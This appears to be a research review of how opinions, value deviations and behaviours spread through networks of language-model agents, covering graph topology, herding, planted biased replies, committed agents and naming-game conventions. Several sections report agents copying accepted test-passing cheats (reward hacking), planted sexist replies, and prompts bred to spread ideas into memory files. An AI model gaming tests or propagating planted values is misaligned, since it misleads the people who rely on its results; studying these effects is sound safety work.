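Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates left the range. These figures overstate the failure of averaging, because one seventh of the exchanges paired equal credences, where almost any change leaves the range. Models also drifted when they reconsidered without a peer. For seven of the models, 4% to 13% of updates left the range against the direction of this drift, compared with 38% for the smallest model.

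When the two credences were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer. Some of these may have little to do with the peer. A model that would otherwise rate a myth as false might drop from a planted 50% to 20% regardless of the peer's estimate.

### From single exchanges to groups

Dhayalkar then built a function that predicts an agent's next credence from its own and its peer's. The experiment had measured 49 pairs of credences for each model, claim and wording, and the function interpolates between the nearest of them. To check it, Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds on complete graphs, rings, stars and small-world graphs. Plain averaging made errors in predicting the next round that were 1.3 to 4 times as large as the function's.

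The function also made it practical to simulate 10,000 agents. Each model's function ran for 30 rounds in each of 1,620 settings, which varied the graph, the starting average and the share of agents that never update. The 27 graphs ranged from disconnected to densely connected. Dhayalkar measured connectivity by the average degree and by algebraic connectivity, an eigenvalue that is 0 if the graph is split into separate parts and grows as the parts become better linked.

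For all eight models, connectivity explained 0% of the variation in the final average credence beyond what the starting conditions explained. The starting conditions explained between almost none and 23% of the variation, depending on the model. Much of the rest probably depended on the claim, since most models drifted differently on true and false claims.

A steady drift in credence makes the graph irrelevant to where the group ends up. If every exchange raises an agent's credence by 2 points on average, a group that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 30 rounds, regardless of which agents read each other's messages. The wording of messages changes the drift. With identical graphs and starting points, the simulated 3-billion-parameter Qwen agents ended at an average of 30% when their peers sounded certain and 61% when their peers sounded unsure.

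In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the graph moved a model's final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, whereas final credence differed between models by up to 0.82 when the very small models were included. Even among the five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.14 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Gemma 3, a difference of 0.65.

### How far this result reaches

Each simulated agent read one randomly chosen neighbour per round. An agent with fifty neighbours therefore read no more than an agent with two, and density could change only whose message an agent read. The real groups apparently followed the same rule, since Dhayalkar compared them with averaging over a single observed neighbour. In an ordinary debate among six agents on a complete graph, each agent reads five answers at once. Several matching answers sway a model more than one does, but the experiment did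 not test this effect.

The analysis also concerns which final opinion the agents reach, not how soon they reach it. In the averaging model, a ring and a complete graph lead to the same final opinion, and connectivity predicts how soon the agents reach it. The finding that connectivity does not predict the final opinion is therefore partly expected from that model, at least where all agents have the same degree. It provides little evidence about whether a sparse graph gives a group more time to find an error.

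The agents exchanged estimates without reasons, so none of them could find a mistake in another's calculation. The real groups discussed only two false claims. An effect of 0.11 can matter in practice, for instance if it moves a group from 0.45 to 0.56 and the designer acts on anything above 0.5.

No frontier models were tested, and evidence on larger models is mixed. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues nearly the opposite of Dhayalkar, reporting that changing the order in which the same agents spoke shifted approval rates in three model families, including a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Agents that speak in turn inherit the first speaker's framing, which doesn't happen when agents exchange numbers simultaneously. But the choice of model still matters among frontier models. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks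 collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) tested 22 of them on the same graphs, and under identical conditions the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4.

Dhayalkar's results are a good reason to test the effects of models and wording before those of the graph when agents exchange opinions on a shared question, but they do not justify ignoring who reads whom in every system.

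### What an agent can see and what influences it

An agent may have access to ten messages and follow only one. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the *ValueFlow* group) builds a theory on this difference. Its exposure graph records what each agent could read, and a second graph records how much each source influences that agent.

To get from one to the other, they score source j for reader i by multiplying the reader's exposure to the source by the source's social power. Social power is high for agents whom many others read, especially if those others are powerful too. The scores s then become shares of influence:

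C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β)

β sets how widely an agent spreads its attention. Suppose an agent can read three others with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, their shares of influence equal their scores. At β = 0.1, the first agent gets 99% of the influence, and at β = 10 the shares are nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%.

With very wide attention, the theory tells a designer how many independent opinions a group is worth. If agents keep averaging the opinions they read, each agent's weight in the final consensus is proportional to its degree d. The effective sample size is then

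N_eff = (Σ_i d_i)² / Σ_i d_i²

In a ring of six agents, every agent has degree 2, so N_eff is 12²/24 = 6 and all six opinions have equal weight. In a star of six, the hub has degree 5 and the others have degree 1, so N_eff is only 10²/30, or 3.3, because the hub has half the weight. If agents also count their own opinion, every degree rises by one and the star's N_eff rises to 4.6.

The formula holds only if linked agents read each other, the graph is connected, and the first opinions have independent errors of equal size. Copies of one model rarely have independent errors. By the earlier formula for correlated answers, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the ring's 6 opinions to 1.7 and the star's 3.3 to 1.5, which would remove most of the ring's advantage.

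### Herding and a correction for it

When attention is narrow, almost every agent follows the same powerful source, and that source follows one favourite. Liu and colleagues call this herding. They prove that if each agent gives at most a share ρ of its attention to agents other than its favourite, such a group is equivalent to at most 2/(1 − ρ)² independent opinions, regardless of its size. For ρ = 0.1, this limit is about 2.5.

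The correction gives every source a divisor, which starts at 1. Each reader raises a source's score to the power 1/β and divides the result by the source's divisor before sharing out its attention. After each round, the program multiplies the divisor by the total attention the source received, so the divisor quadruples for a hub that received as much attention as four readers can give. Once the divisors settle, every agent receives the same total attention and every first opinion counts equally. Equal influence is best only if the agents are equally reliable. A variant gives reliable agents more weight, but the designer has to know how reliable they are.

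Liu and colleagues tested this mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. In HiddenBench, each agent holds different clues, and the group has to combine them to find the right option. In a version of the party game Werewolf, each villager holds one clue to the werewolf's identity. They put a misleading agent at the hub. In HiddenBench, this agent always gave the same wrong answer, and in Werewolf, it was the werewolf itself.

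| Groups that found the right answer | HiddenBench, narrow attention | HiddenBench, wide | Werewolf, narrow | Werewolf, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hub | 8% | 73% | 0% | 87% |
| Misleading hub, with prices | 67% | 60% | 55% | 48% |
| Hub does not mislead | 58% | 72% | 71% | 91% |

(HiddenBench had eight agents and Werewolf six. Narrow means β = 0.1 and wide means β = 10.)

Prices raised accuracy in the groups with narrow attention but lowered it when attention was already wide. They worked less well in larger games of Werewolf. With 16 players and narrow attention, they raised the success rate from 0% to only 24%. Even when the werewolf did not mislead anyone, such groups succeeded 16% of the time, presumably because players who read only one source never saw the other clues.

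"Attention" is a slightly misleading name because β is not a property of the language model. The program ranks an agent's peers by influence and copies their messages into the prompt until it has covered 90% of the total influence. At β = 0.1, an agent typically receives only the hub's message. The experiment therefore changes whose messages each agent reads, so it is better evidence that topology matters than that models ignore most of what they read.

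The effect was much weaker elsewhere. In an ordinary debate on hard multiple-choice questions, widening attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%. In a graph-colouring task, where neighbours have to choose different colours, groups of 16 averaged 9.3 conflicts with two strong agents at the best-connected positions and 15.1 with the same agents at the edge. On small-world graphs, which lack strong hubs, the advantage of the best-connected positions shrank to 2.2 conflicts, and with 32 agents it reversed. In a programming task with separate subtasks, a central position helped in some repetitions and hurt in others.

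These findings are compatible with Dhayalkar's because the tasks differ. Dhayalkar's agents were copies of one model judging the same claim, so no agent held a fact that the others needed. In HiddenBench, a missing connection can keep a decisive clue from reaching the other agents. The graph therefore probably matters more when agents hold different information, or when many agents read the output of an unreliable one.

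Even then, connected agents do not always pass on what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also split the evidence for 200 questions among five Llama agents that could all read one another. They chose the right answer from four options 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and every agent mentioned all its private evidence in only 6% of cases. A single agent that received the complete evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with the group's 23,604. If the material fits into one context, a comparison with a single agent should come before any test of graphs.

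## Measuring how far one agent's value deviation spreads

When six agents advise a company on a product fault, there is no answer key to show whether one agent with unusual priorities has made the others' advice worse. The designer can only measure how far the others move towards that agent's view. This depends partly on whether the deviant agent revises its own view after reading the others. If it does, its influence weakens as its view moves closer to theirs, whereas an agent that never updates keeps its full influence.

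### The weight of one starting view

Suppose five agents score 3 out of 10 on "preserving public image" and the sixth starts at 9. In the averaging model, if agents weight themselves and every neighbour equally, each agent's weight in the final consensus is proportional to its degree plus one. In a star of six, this value is 6 for the hub and 2 for each of the five outer agents, which adds up to 16, so the hub's starting score has a weight of 6/16 and each outer agent's has 2/16.

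| Where the deviant sits | Weight of its starting view | Group average after one round | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.375 | 5.67 | 5.25 |
| Edge of a star | 0.125 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Ring | 0.167 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Complete graph | 0.167 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The ring only delays the deviant's influence. After one round, three of the ring's agents haven't read the deviant's view and still score 3, but the group ends at 4, as it does on the complete graph. Removing connections evenly doesn't protect the group in this model. If the deviant is the hub of a star, stopping after one round increases its effect on the group, because the five outer agents have already moved to 6 and only the hub, now at 4, has read their original views.

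Averaging spreads a deviation across the group but never removes it. Language models also have habitual answers from their training, which might pull them back from the deviation, but this has to be measured.

### How *ValueFlow* scores a value

In *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues score each value by averaging a judge model's ratings of an agent's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. For three questions, answering "yes" means rejecting the value, so the program reverses those ratings before averaging.

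To find out how strongly an agent responds to its peers, they showed it answers from five other agents. Some of these had prompts that made them strongly endorse or reject the value. Liu and colleagues varied this mixture and fitted a straight line to the results:

y_i = βx̄_i + c + ε_i

Here x̄_i is the average score of the answers the agent read in mixture i, y_i is the agent's own score afterwards, c is a constant and ε_i is the error. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.56 and one of the five peers moves from 3 to 9, the average the agent reads rises by 1.2 points and the agent's own score rises by about 0.67.

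A second measure, system susceptibility, covers a whole graph:

SS = (1/|O|) Σ_v |y_v(perturbed) − y_v(normal)| / Δ

The sum runs over the output agents O, whose answers count as the group's result. Δ is the distance between the perturbed agent's normal score and its target, the extreme score (0 or 10) that the perturbation pushes it toward. If the perturbed agent normally scores 4, the target is 10, and the only output agent moves from 4 to 5.2, then SS is 1.2/6, or 0.2.

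Liu and colleagues perturb an agent by adding extreme answers to what it reads, so it still takes account of its other inputs. The formula ignores the direction of a shift, so an output agent that moves away from the deviant raises SS as much as one that follows it. Random variation between runs also raises SS.

### Differences between models and values

Average susceptibility over the 56 values ranged from 0.325 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.605 for Gemma 3 27B, so the same peers would move Gemma almost twice as far as Llama.

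β varied more across values than across models. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, so the agent moved about as far as its peers' average did. Values concerned with other people and nature averaged 0.447, while the three other broad groups in the Schwartz survey averaged between 0.605 and 0.617. Liu and colleagues conclude that widely shared, prosocial values are less prone to drift, but pleasure and enjoying life, which are not especially prosocial, averaged only 0.424.

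Some values may appear less susceptible than they are because of how their questions are scored. Social power was among the least susceptible values, but the dataset counts "yes" to "Do you feel the need to control others?" as rejecting social power, although it sounds like an endorsement. People who checked a sample of 168 questions agreed with the intended scoring direction for 87% of them. A question scored backwards cancels out one scored correctly, so an agent could follow its peers closely and still appear resistant.

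The ranking of values was fairly stable when a different judge model scored the answers (rank correlation 0.86) and less stable with new questions (0.60). Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents merely follow confident peers. Across ten values, assertive answers with no value content moved the agent's score over a range of 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 for answers that expressed the value. About a third of the movement may therefore be a response to tone.

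Agents were also more susceptible when their peers answered from different backgrounds, such as different countries and fields of work, than when all the peers shared one background, even though the average value score the agents read was about the same in both cases.

### Reach, centrality and dilution

Liu and colleagues then perturbed one agent at a time in six graphs, all running on Qwen3-8B.

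| Graph | Agents | Average system susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh (several neighbours per agent) | 6 | 0.212 |
| Chain | 6 | 0.160 |
| Star | 6 | 0.133 |
| Layered, smaller version | 9 | 0.124 |
| Layered, larger version | 11 | 0.112 |
| Tree | 4 | 0.109 |

(These figures divide by the shift that the perturbed agent actually made, instead of the intended one.)

The graphs differ in size, so the table does not establish that trees are safest, and Liu and colleagues advise against ranking the graphs by these averages. Comparisons between positions within one graph are more reliable. A deviation had more effect when the perturbed agent could reach more of the output agents and when it was central. It had less effect when the perturbed agent read answers from many unperturbed peers, because those answers diluted the extreme ones.

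They tried to predict the spread from these features alone, by multiplying β by the share of output agents that the perturbed agent can reach and dividing by one plus the number of agents it reads. The formula explained only 12% of the variation. Its predictions correlated with the measured spread at 0.67 in the mesh but at −0.23 in the star, so a designer can't rely on a diagram of the graph to find its weak points.

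Averages also understate the worst cases. In another 60 tests, the output agent that moved most shifted 2.4 times as far as the average one, and in a quarter of the tests it moved by more than 0.3 times the intended perturbation.

### Fading along chains and layers

Under the linear model, each agent in a chain reads one other agent and passes on a share β of the deviation, so β^k of the original deviation remains after k steps. With β = 0.56, a deviation of 6 points falls to 3.4, then 1.9, then 1.1, which is about 18% of the original.

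Now suppose the agents stand in layers of five, and each reads all five agents in the layer before. One deviant in the first layer moves the average that the second layer reads by only a fifth of its deviation, so each agent there shifts by 0.56/5, or 0.11. The third layer then reads five answers that have all shifted the same way, so from there on each layer shrinks the deviation only by a factor of β, with no further fivefold dilution.

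| Model | Average β | Left after three steps of a chain | Left three layers later, in layers of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.605 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.452 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.325 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

Under averaging, an agent's view comes entirely from its own previous opinion and the opinions it reads, so a deviation persists. In this model, β is usually below 1, and the constant c pulls the agent back toward its usual answer at every step. If agents behave this way, longer paths do protect a group.

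A deviation early in the chain therefore reaches more agents, but a later one does more harm to the final answer. In a chain of six with β = 0.56, a deviation of 1 point in the first agent moves the five later agents by 1.2 points in total, but the last agent by only 0.06. The same deviation in the fifth agent moves only the last agent, by 0.56.

Liu and colleagues tested three values of β, with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, in layers of five agents. The deviation persisted at the highest slope and faded within the early rounds at the lowest. But they perturbed all five agents in the first layer, so this experiment does not test how a single agent's deviation is diluted.

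### When a deviation does not fade

Liu and colleagues also built a small writing team in which a planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it, and a reviser polished it. They told only the planner, in its prompt, that it strongly held a certain value. A judge model from another company scored each text from 1 to 7 on how far it endorsed that value.

| Value and condition | Outline | Draft | Final text |
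|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment, normal planner | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment, deviant planner | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security, normal planner | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security, deviant planner | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The deviation barely faded, although at Qwen3-8B's average β of 0.56, less than a third of it should have remained after two steps. The result for detachment is consistent with that value's own β of 0.99, which predicts almost no loss. But national security has a β of 0.81, so the final text should have scored about 6.0, and it scored 7.00. The scale may hide some fading, since a text cannot score above 7.

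The agents' jobs probably explain more. In the questionnaire experiments, agents examined other answers and then gave their own, whereas the drafter had to turn an outline into an essay, so keeping the planner's stance was part of doing the job well. A β measured on opinions may therefore be far too low for a connection that carries instructions.

A deviation can even grow as it passes between agents. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested chains of four agents without planting a deviant. The agents divided a probability among three people who differed in age, gender and race, for instance as candidates for one opportunity. The probabilities became more unequal from agent to agent in all eight models tested, and also in three more complex layouts, including a fully connected one. Part of this could be ordinary confidence, because any agent that finds a reason to prefer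 one person will shift probability towards that person. But the groups also showed consistent demographic preferences, such as for younger people.

A model's tendency toward its usual answer isn't always a safeguard either. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups running on four of the eight models grew confident in false claims, regardless of the communication graph.

### One planted reply in five graphs of equal size

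*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of communication graphs when the deviating agent can still be influenced by the others. Five agents predicted, from a person's record, whether that person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would return to hospital. The program replaced one agent's answer in a single reply with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added an openly sexist reason. That agent answered normally afterwards. Chataigner and colleagues ran each group with and without the substitution, using the same random seeds, and counted the later decisions that changed.

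With Qwen3-8B, planting a reply in the first agent of a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. In a star, a planted reply at the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own later ones. On a complete graph, and on a mesh where each agent read three others, few decisions changed until four of the five agents had planted replies. Even then, an average of only 12% changed on the complete graph and 10% on the mesh.

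These results fit the idea of dilution, since an agent in the chain reads one reply and an agent on the complete graph reads four. But the graphs also differed in when agents read other replies and how the final answer was decided. On the complete graph and the mesh, all agents first answered alone, and a vote decided at the end. In the chain and the star, most agents read another reply before answering, and one agent decided. Having agents answer alone first may account for some of the protection.

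The straight-line model fits less well. Planting deviant replies in one to three of the star's four outer agents left the centre's final decisions almost unchanged, while planting them in all four changed 13.5% of its decisions. Under a straight-line model, three deviant replies would have had about three quarters of the effect of four. One honest reply was apparently enough to keep the centre from changing its decision.

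A deviation did not always weaken when it passed through another agent. In a ring of agents that answered in turn, the first agent also made the final decision. Planting a reply in the fifth agent, which the first agent reads directly, changed about 14% of final decisions. Planting one a step further away changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the intermediate agent made the bias less obvious by paraphrasing it.

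Qwen3-8B's decisions moved towards the planted bias. Gemma 4 26B also changed many decisions in chains, but mostly away from the bias. Random replies made Qwen3-8B change many decisions in no clear direction, so a count of changed decisions alone would have made instability look like influence.

### Cheating among 20,000 agents

A shift in expressed priorities matters most when it changes what agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting how it works instead of doing the task. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents wrote programs for problems that each had one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test and to report any task they could not complete.

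Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of teammates' programs, including some that had cheated and were labeled "accepted".

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

(The figures are the share of agents that cheated. The record also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single Luna agents cheated after reading only this sentence, against 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without it.)

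One accepted cheat produced most of the effect, and two more added little. In the star above, by contrast, three deviant replies out of four had almost no effect. The results differ probably because every honest program fails the faulty test, so a working cheat is the only code in the record that passes. Honest teammates can outweigh a deviant opinion, but agents can still copy a method they have seen work. Models differed, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

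Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent read the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The 44% and 2% show that cheating was local, but they don't measure how much cheating each neighbour caused. On a second problem, which made up a third of the submissions, nobody cheated. If the 2% includes those agents, part of the gap between the two figures comes from the difference between the problems. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail (14%, against 0% with an empty record), so some cheating would have arisen without a cheater nearby. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of causation, because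 Vaid changed only what the agents read.

Vaid compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, with random networks, in which the program had reshuffled the links. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, as one would expect if shortcuts carry a deviation to new parts of a network. But agents in one network influence each other, so the comparison rests on a few networks rather than thousands of independent agents, and Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference. Both kinds of network had the same density, so the experiment did not test whether fewer connections would have slowed the spread.

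Warnings had a larger effect than the layout. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% when honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they did not. In small teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then read them also cheated.

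### Where information enters the network

An agent's position also affects how correct information spreads. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) connected 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B and asked them questions about books, news and recent changes to Wikipedia. In the standard set-up, 35% of the agents received a text with the right answer, and the others received randomly chosen texts, some of them incomplete, wrong or empty. The agents exchanged answers for ten rounds.

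More agents ended with the right answer when the correct texts went to influential agents, meaning those at the start of a chain, at the top of a tree, or with the most connections in a network with a few strong hubs. Placing the texts with peripheral agents changed little. Because "influential" meant something different in each graph, the experiment is better at comparing positions than at ranking the three graphs. When the texts went to random agents, results varied most on the network with hubs, presumably because chance decided what the hubs received.

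Jain and colleagues found that the start of a chain was influential, while Chataigner and colleagues found that planted replies generally did more damage near the end. The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Jain and colleagues counted how many agents were right, which favours positions that reach many others. Chataigner and colleagues looked at the agents that answered afterwards and at the final decision, and a late reply reaches that decision before other agents can correct it.

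Outcomes varied less between networks when agents sent longer messages. On questions about books, when agents passed on only their answers, an average of 54% of the agents ended up right, with a standard deviation of 41 points, so some networks must have ended almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong. With messages of up to 100 tokens, the average was 70% and the standard deviation was 5 points.

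### Words, actions and lasting change

*ValueFlow* records which values an agent expresses, but an agent that praises honesty may still special-case a test. Vaid records actions but does not show that an agent's priorities have changed, since the agent may have copied code that worked. Neither shows that any change lasts after the agents stop reading each other's output.

Vaid tested this with a second problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the change therefore depended on the earlier conversation remaining in context.

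Memory files can carry a deviation further if agents choose to write it down. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six programming agents a prompt to spread an idea, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. At the end, the other agents received a warning that the program was about to wipe their context. An agent counted as converted only if it had clearly argued for the idea in its memory file after that warning. Conversion was common for some models when the first agent could message everyone. It stayed rare when the first agent could message only one other agent, which could then message the rest.

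This is direct evidence that a bottleneck can slow a value deviation. But Papadopoulos and colleagues bred the prompts by selecting those that spread best on the fully connected layout, so prompts bred for the bottleneck might spread better through it. A brief warning in the agents' own prompts protected them almost completely.

Training can make the first agent's deviation permanent. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to cheat on tests, then showed their programs to models that had not received this training. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in the same way in 85% of its programs, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Along chains of such agents, honest programs usually diluted the cheating. On hard tasks, where few honest programs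 passed, the cheating often persisted after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one form of cheating grew as the comments defending it became more persuasive.

In these tests, only the source had changed permanently, because the readers' parameters stayed the same. Vaid considers it an open problem whether accepted cheats that enter a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

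### A protocol for testing a deviation

A designer can combine the better features of these experiments into one test.

1. Choose a value and an action that depends on it. For the product fault, this could be the score for "preserving public image" and whether the final advice is to announce the fault. Have people check the direction of every question, and keep some questions in reserve.
2. Run the group several times without a deviant and record each agent's score and action in every round. The differences between these runs are the random variation.
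3. Replace one agent's first reply with a fixed deviant reply, then let that agent continue normally. Start from the same first answers and random seeds as in the runs without a deviant.
4. Repeat this for each distinct position and each graph. Keep the number of agents, the blind first drafts and the final voting rule the same.
5. As controls, plant a reply with the same confident tone but no value content, and a reply with random content.
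6. Record how far each of the other agents moves towards the deviant, counting moves away from it as negative. Report the average, the agent that moved most, and the final action.
7. Afterwards, give the agents a new task in three versions: with the old conversation, with only their notes or memory files, and with neither.

Suppose the planted reply scores 6 points above the other agents and moves them 1.1 points towards it on average, while the tone-only reply moves them 0.4 points. The net effect is 0.7 points, or 12% of the deviation, compared with 18% without the control.

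Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. If the average shift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two graphs has a standard error of 0.35 points with 16 independent runs on each. A real difference of half a point could easily go unnoticed. With 64 runs on each graph, the standard error falls to 0.18. Pairing the runs by their first answers may reduce the number needed.

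The results can guide other design choices as well as the choice of graph. If the agent in one position affects the final advice much more than the others do, the designer can put a less susceptible model there or let that agent read output from more peers before it answers. If the agents' actions change but their expressed values do not, they may be copying a method, and the designer should check each agent's work before any other agent can read it.

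## Agents that never change their position

In most of the tests in the previous section, one agent gave a planted deviant reply and could then revise its view like the others. A committed agent never changes its stated position. An attacker may have rewritten its prompt, or a designer may have told it never to compromise on some point. Sparse connections slow the spread of a deviant view from either kind of agent, but if the agent is committed, they may only delay it.

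### One committed agent among six

Suppose again that five agents score 3 on "preserving public image" and the sixth scores 9. If the sixth agent also updates, averaging brings all six to 4 on a ring or a complete graph. If it never updates, everyone ends at 9 on any connected graph. The other agents stop changing only when each one's score equals the average of the scores it reads. For the agent with the lowest score, this requires all its neighbours to have the same score. The same is then true of their neighbours, and so on along a path to the agent at 9, so the lowest score must also be 9.

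The connections affect only how long this takes. On the complete graph, each ordinary agent gives the committed one a weight of 1/6, so the gap between them shrinks to 5/6 of its size each round. The table gives the same calculation for other layouts. An agent's contact share is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees.

| Position of the committed agent | Contact share | Average of the other five after two rounds | Rounds until 90% of the average gap has closed |
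|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 50% | 7.5 | 4 |
| Complete graph | 17% | 4.8 | 13 |
| Ring | 17% | 4.3 | 24 |
| Edge of a star | 10% | 3.6 | 35 |

A ring keeps the group half a point closer to its original view than a complete graph does in a two-round debate, but it makes no difference to the outcome in a system that runs for weeks. The committed agent's position in a star matters more than whether the network is a ring or a complete graph.

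Averaging has no threshold, since even one committed agent among thousands wins eventually. Groups that have settled on a convention behave differently.

### The naming game

A convention is an arbitrary choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, that works because everyone makes the same one. Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which a program repeatedly picks two agents and each chooses a word without seeing the other's. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few interactions, and the rules don't reward agreement across the whole group.

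Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one language model play this game with ten letters as the possible words. A match earned 100 points, a mismatch cost 50, and agents remembered five interactions. With three of the four models, the whole group used a single letter by the fifteenth population round. (A population round is as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, so each agent takes part twice on average.)

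They then tested whether committed agents could overturn a convention. Every ordinary agent started with a memory full of successful matches on one word, while the committed agents always used another. When the number of committed agents was below a critical threshold, the ordinary agents kept the old convention, but above it the whole group switched.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. One agent was enough to overturn one convention among 48 copies of Llama 3 70B, while overturning a different convention among 24 copies of Llama 2 70B took 16. With Llama 3.1 70B, one convention collapsed without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of 25% of the group, and theoretical models had predicted 10% to 40%.

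Much of this variation comes from the words themselves. When only two words are available, groups that start without a convention settle on one of them more often, even if single agents show no preference. Ashery and colleagues call the more frequent word the strong convention and the other the weak one. Overturning the strong convention took a larger number of committed agents than overturning the weak one.

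A simplified version of the game shows why there is a threshold. Suppose any two agents in a large group can meet, and each agent uses whichever of two words most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed to the new word, an ordinary agent rarely meets three committed agents in five interactions, so the share of ordinary agents using the new word stays at about 1%. With 16% committed, that share levels off at about 8%. With 17%, each switch makes further switches likely enough that the old word disappears. Memory protects the convention here because one partner in five using the new word is not enough to change an agent's choice.

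### Group size, rival words and memory

Thresholds found with 24 agents may not apply to larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, made large groups practical to simulate by replacing live models with a table. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so they recorded the probability that a model gave to each word in every state. Simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from live models.

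Larger groups were more predictable. When simulated GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", 60% of groups of three settled on "African", compared with 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and essentially all groups of 1,000. A group's preference could also be the opposite of its members' individual preferences. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to prefer "gay". Questioning one agent is therefore not enough for a designer to find out which convention will be hard to overturn.

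In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold itself can also rise or fall as a fully connected group grows, before it levels off. In large groups of one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Attackers can sometimes get around a high threshold by first moving the group to a third word, but fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. Still, a convention that withstands one rival may be vulnerable to another, so testing it against a single rival is not enough.

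All these groups were fully connected. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) put 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the eight Mason–Watts graphs, where each agent has three neighbours. They ran 432 games with ten letters and no committed agents, and varied how many interactions each agent remembered.

| | Short paths, memory of 2 | Short paths, memory of 10 | Long paths, memory of 2 | Long paths, memory of 10 |
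|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population rounds until the number of letters in use settled | 26 | 38 | 58 | 12 |
| Interactions that ended in a match, last 50 interactions | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |

(They call the graphs with long paths "centralized", but these graphs have no hubs. Many of their agents sit in dense clusters.)

Longer memory made groups settle more slowly on graphs with short paths and faster on graphs with long paths. The faster groups settled without reaching consensus. Different clusters had settled on different letters, but agents mostly met partners from their own cluster, so a high rate of matches between neighbours can hide a divided group. On both kinds of graph, longer memory left more letters in use. The games stopped after 100 population rounds, so some of the divisions might have disappeared later.

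### Up to 100,000 agents on four graphs

The largest study of how connections affect conventions among language-model agents is *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). It reuses the probability tables from the study of group size, which cover GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with 11 pairs of words each. The agents number from 1,000 to 100,000, remember five interactions, and play for up to 100,000 population rounds on four kinds of graph:

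- On the complete graph, any two agents can meet.
- The hub graph has very unequal degrees. With 10,000 agents, degrees run from 4 to 100, with an average of 8.6.
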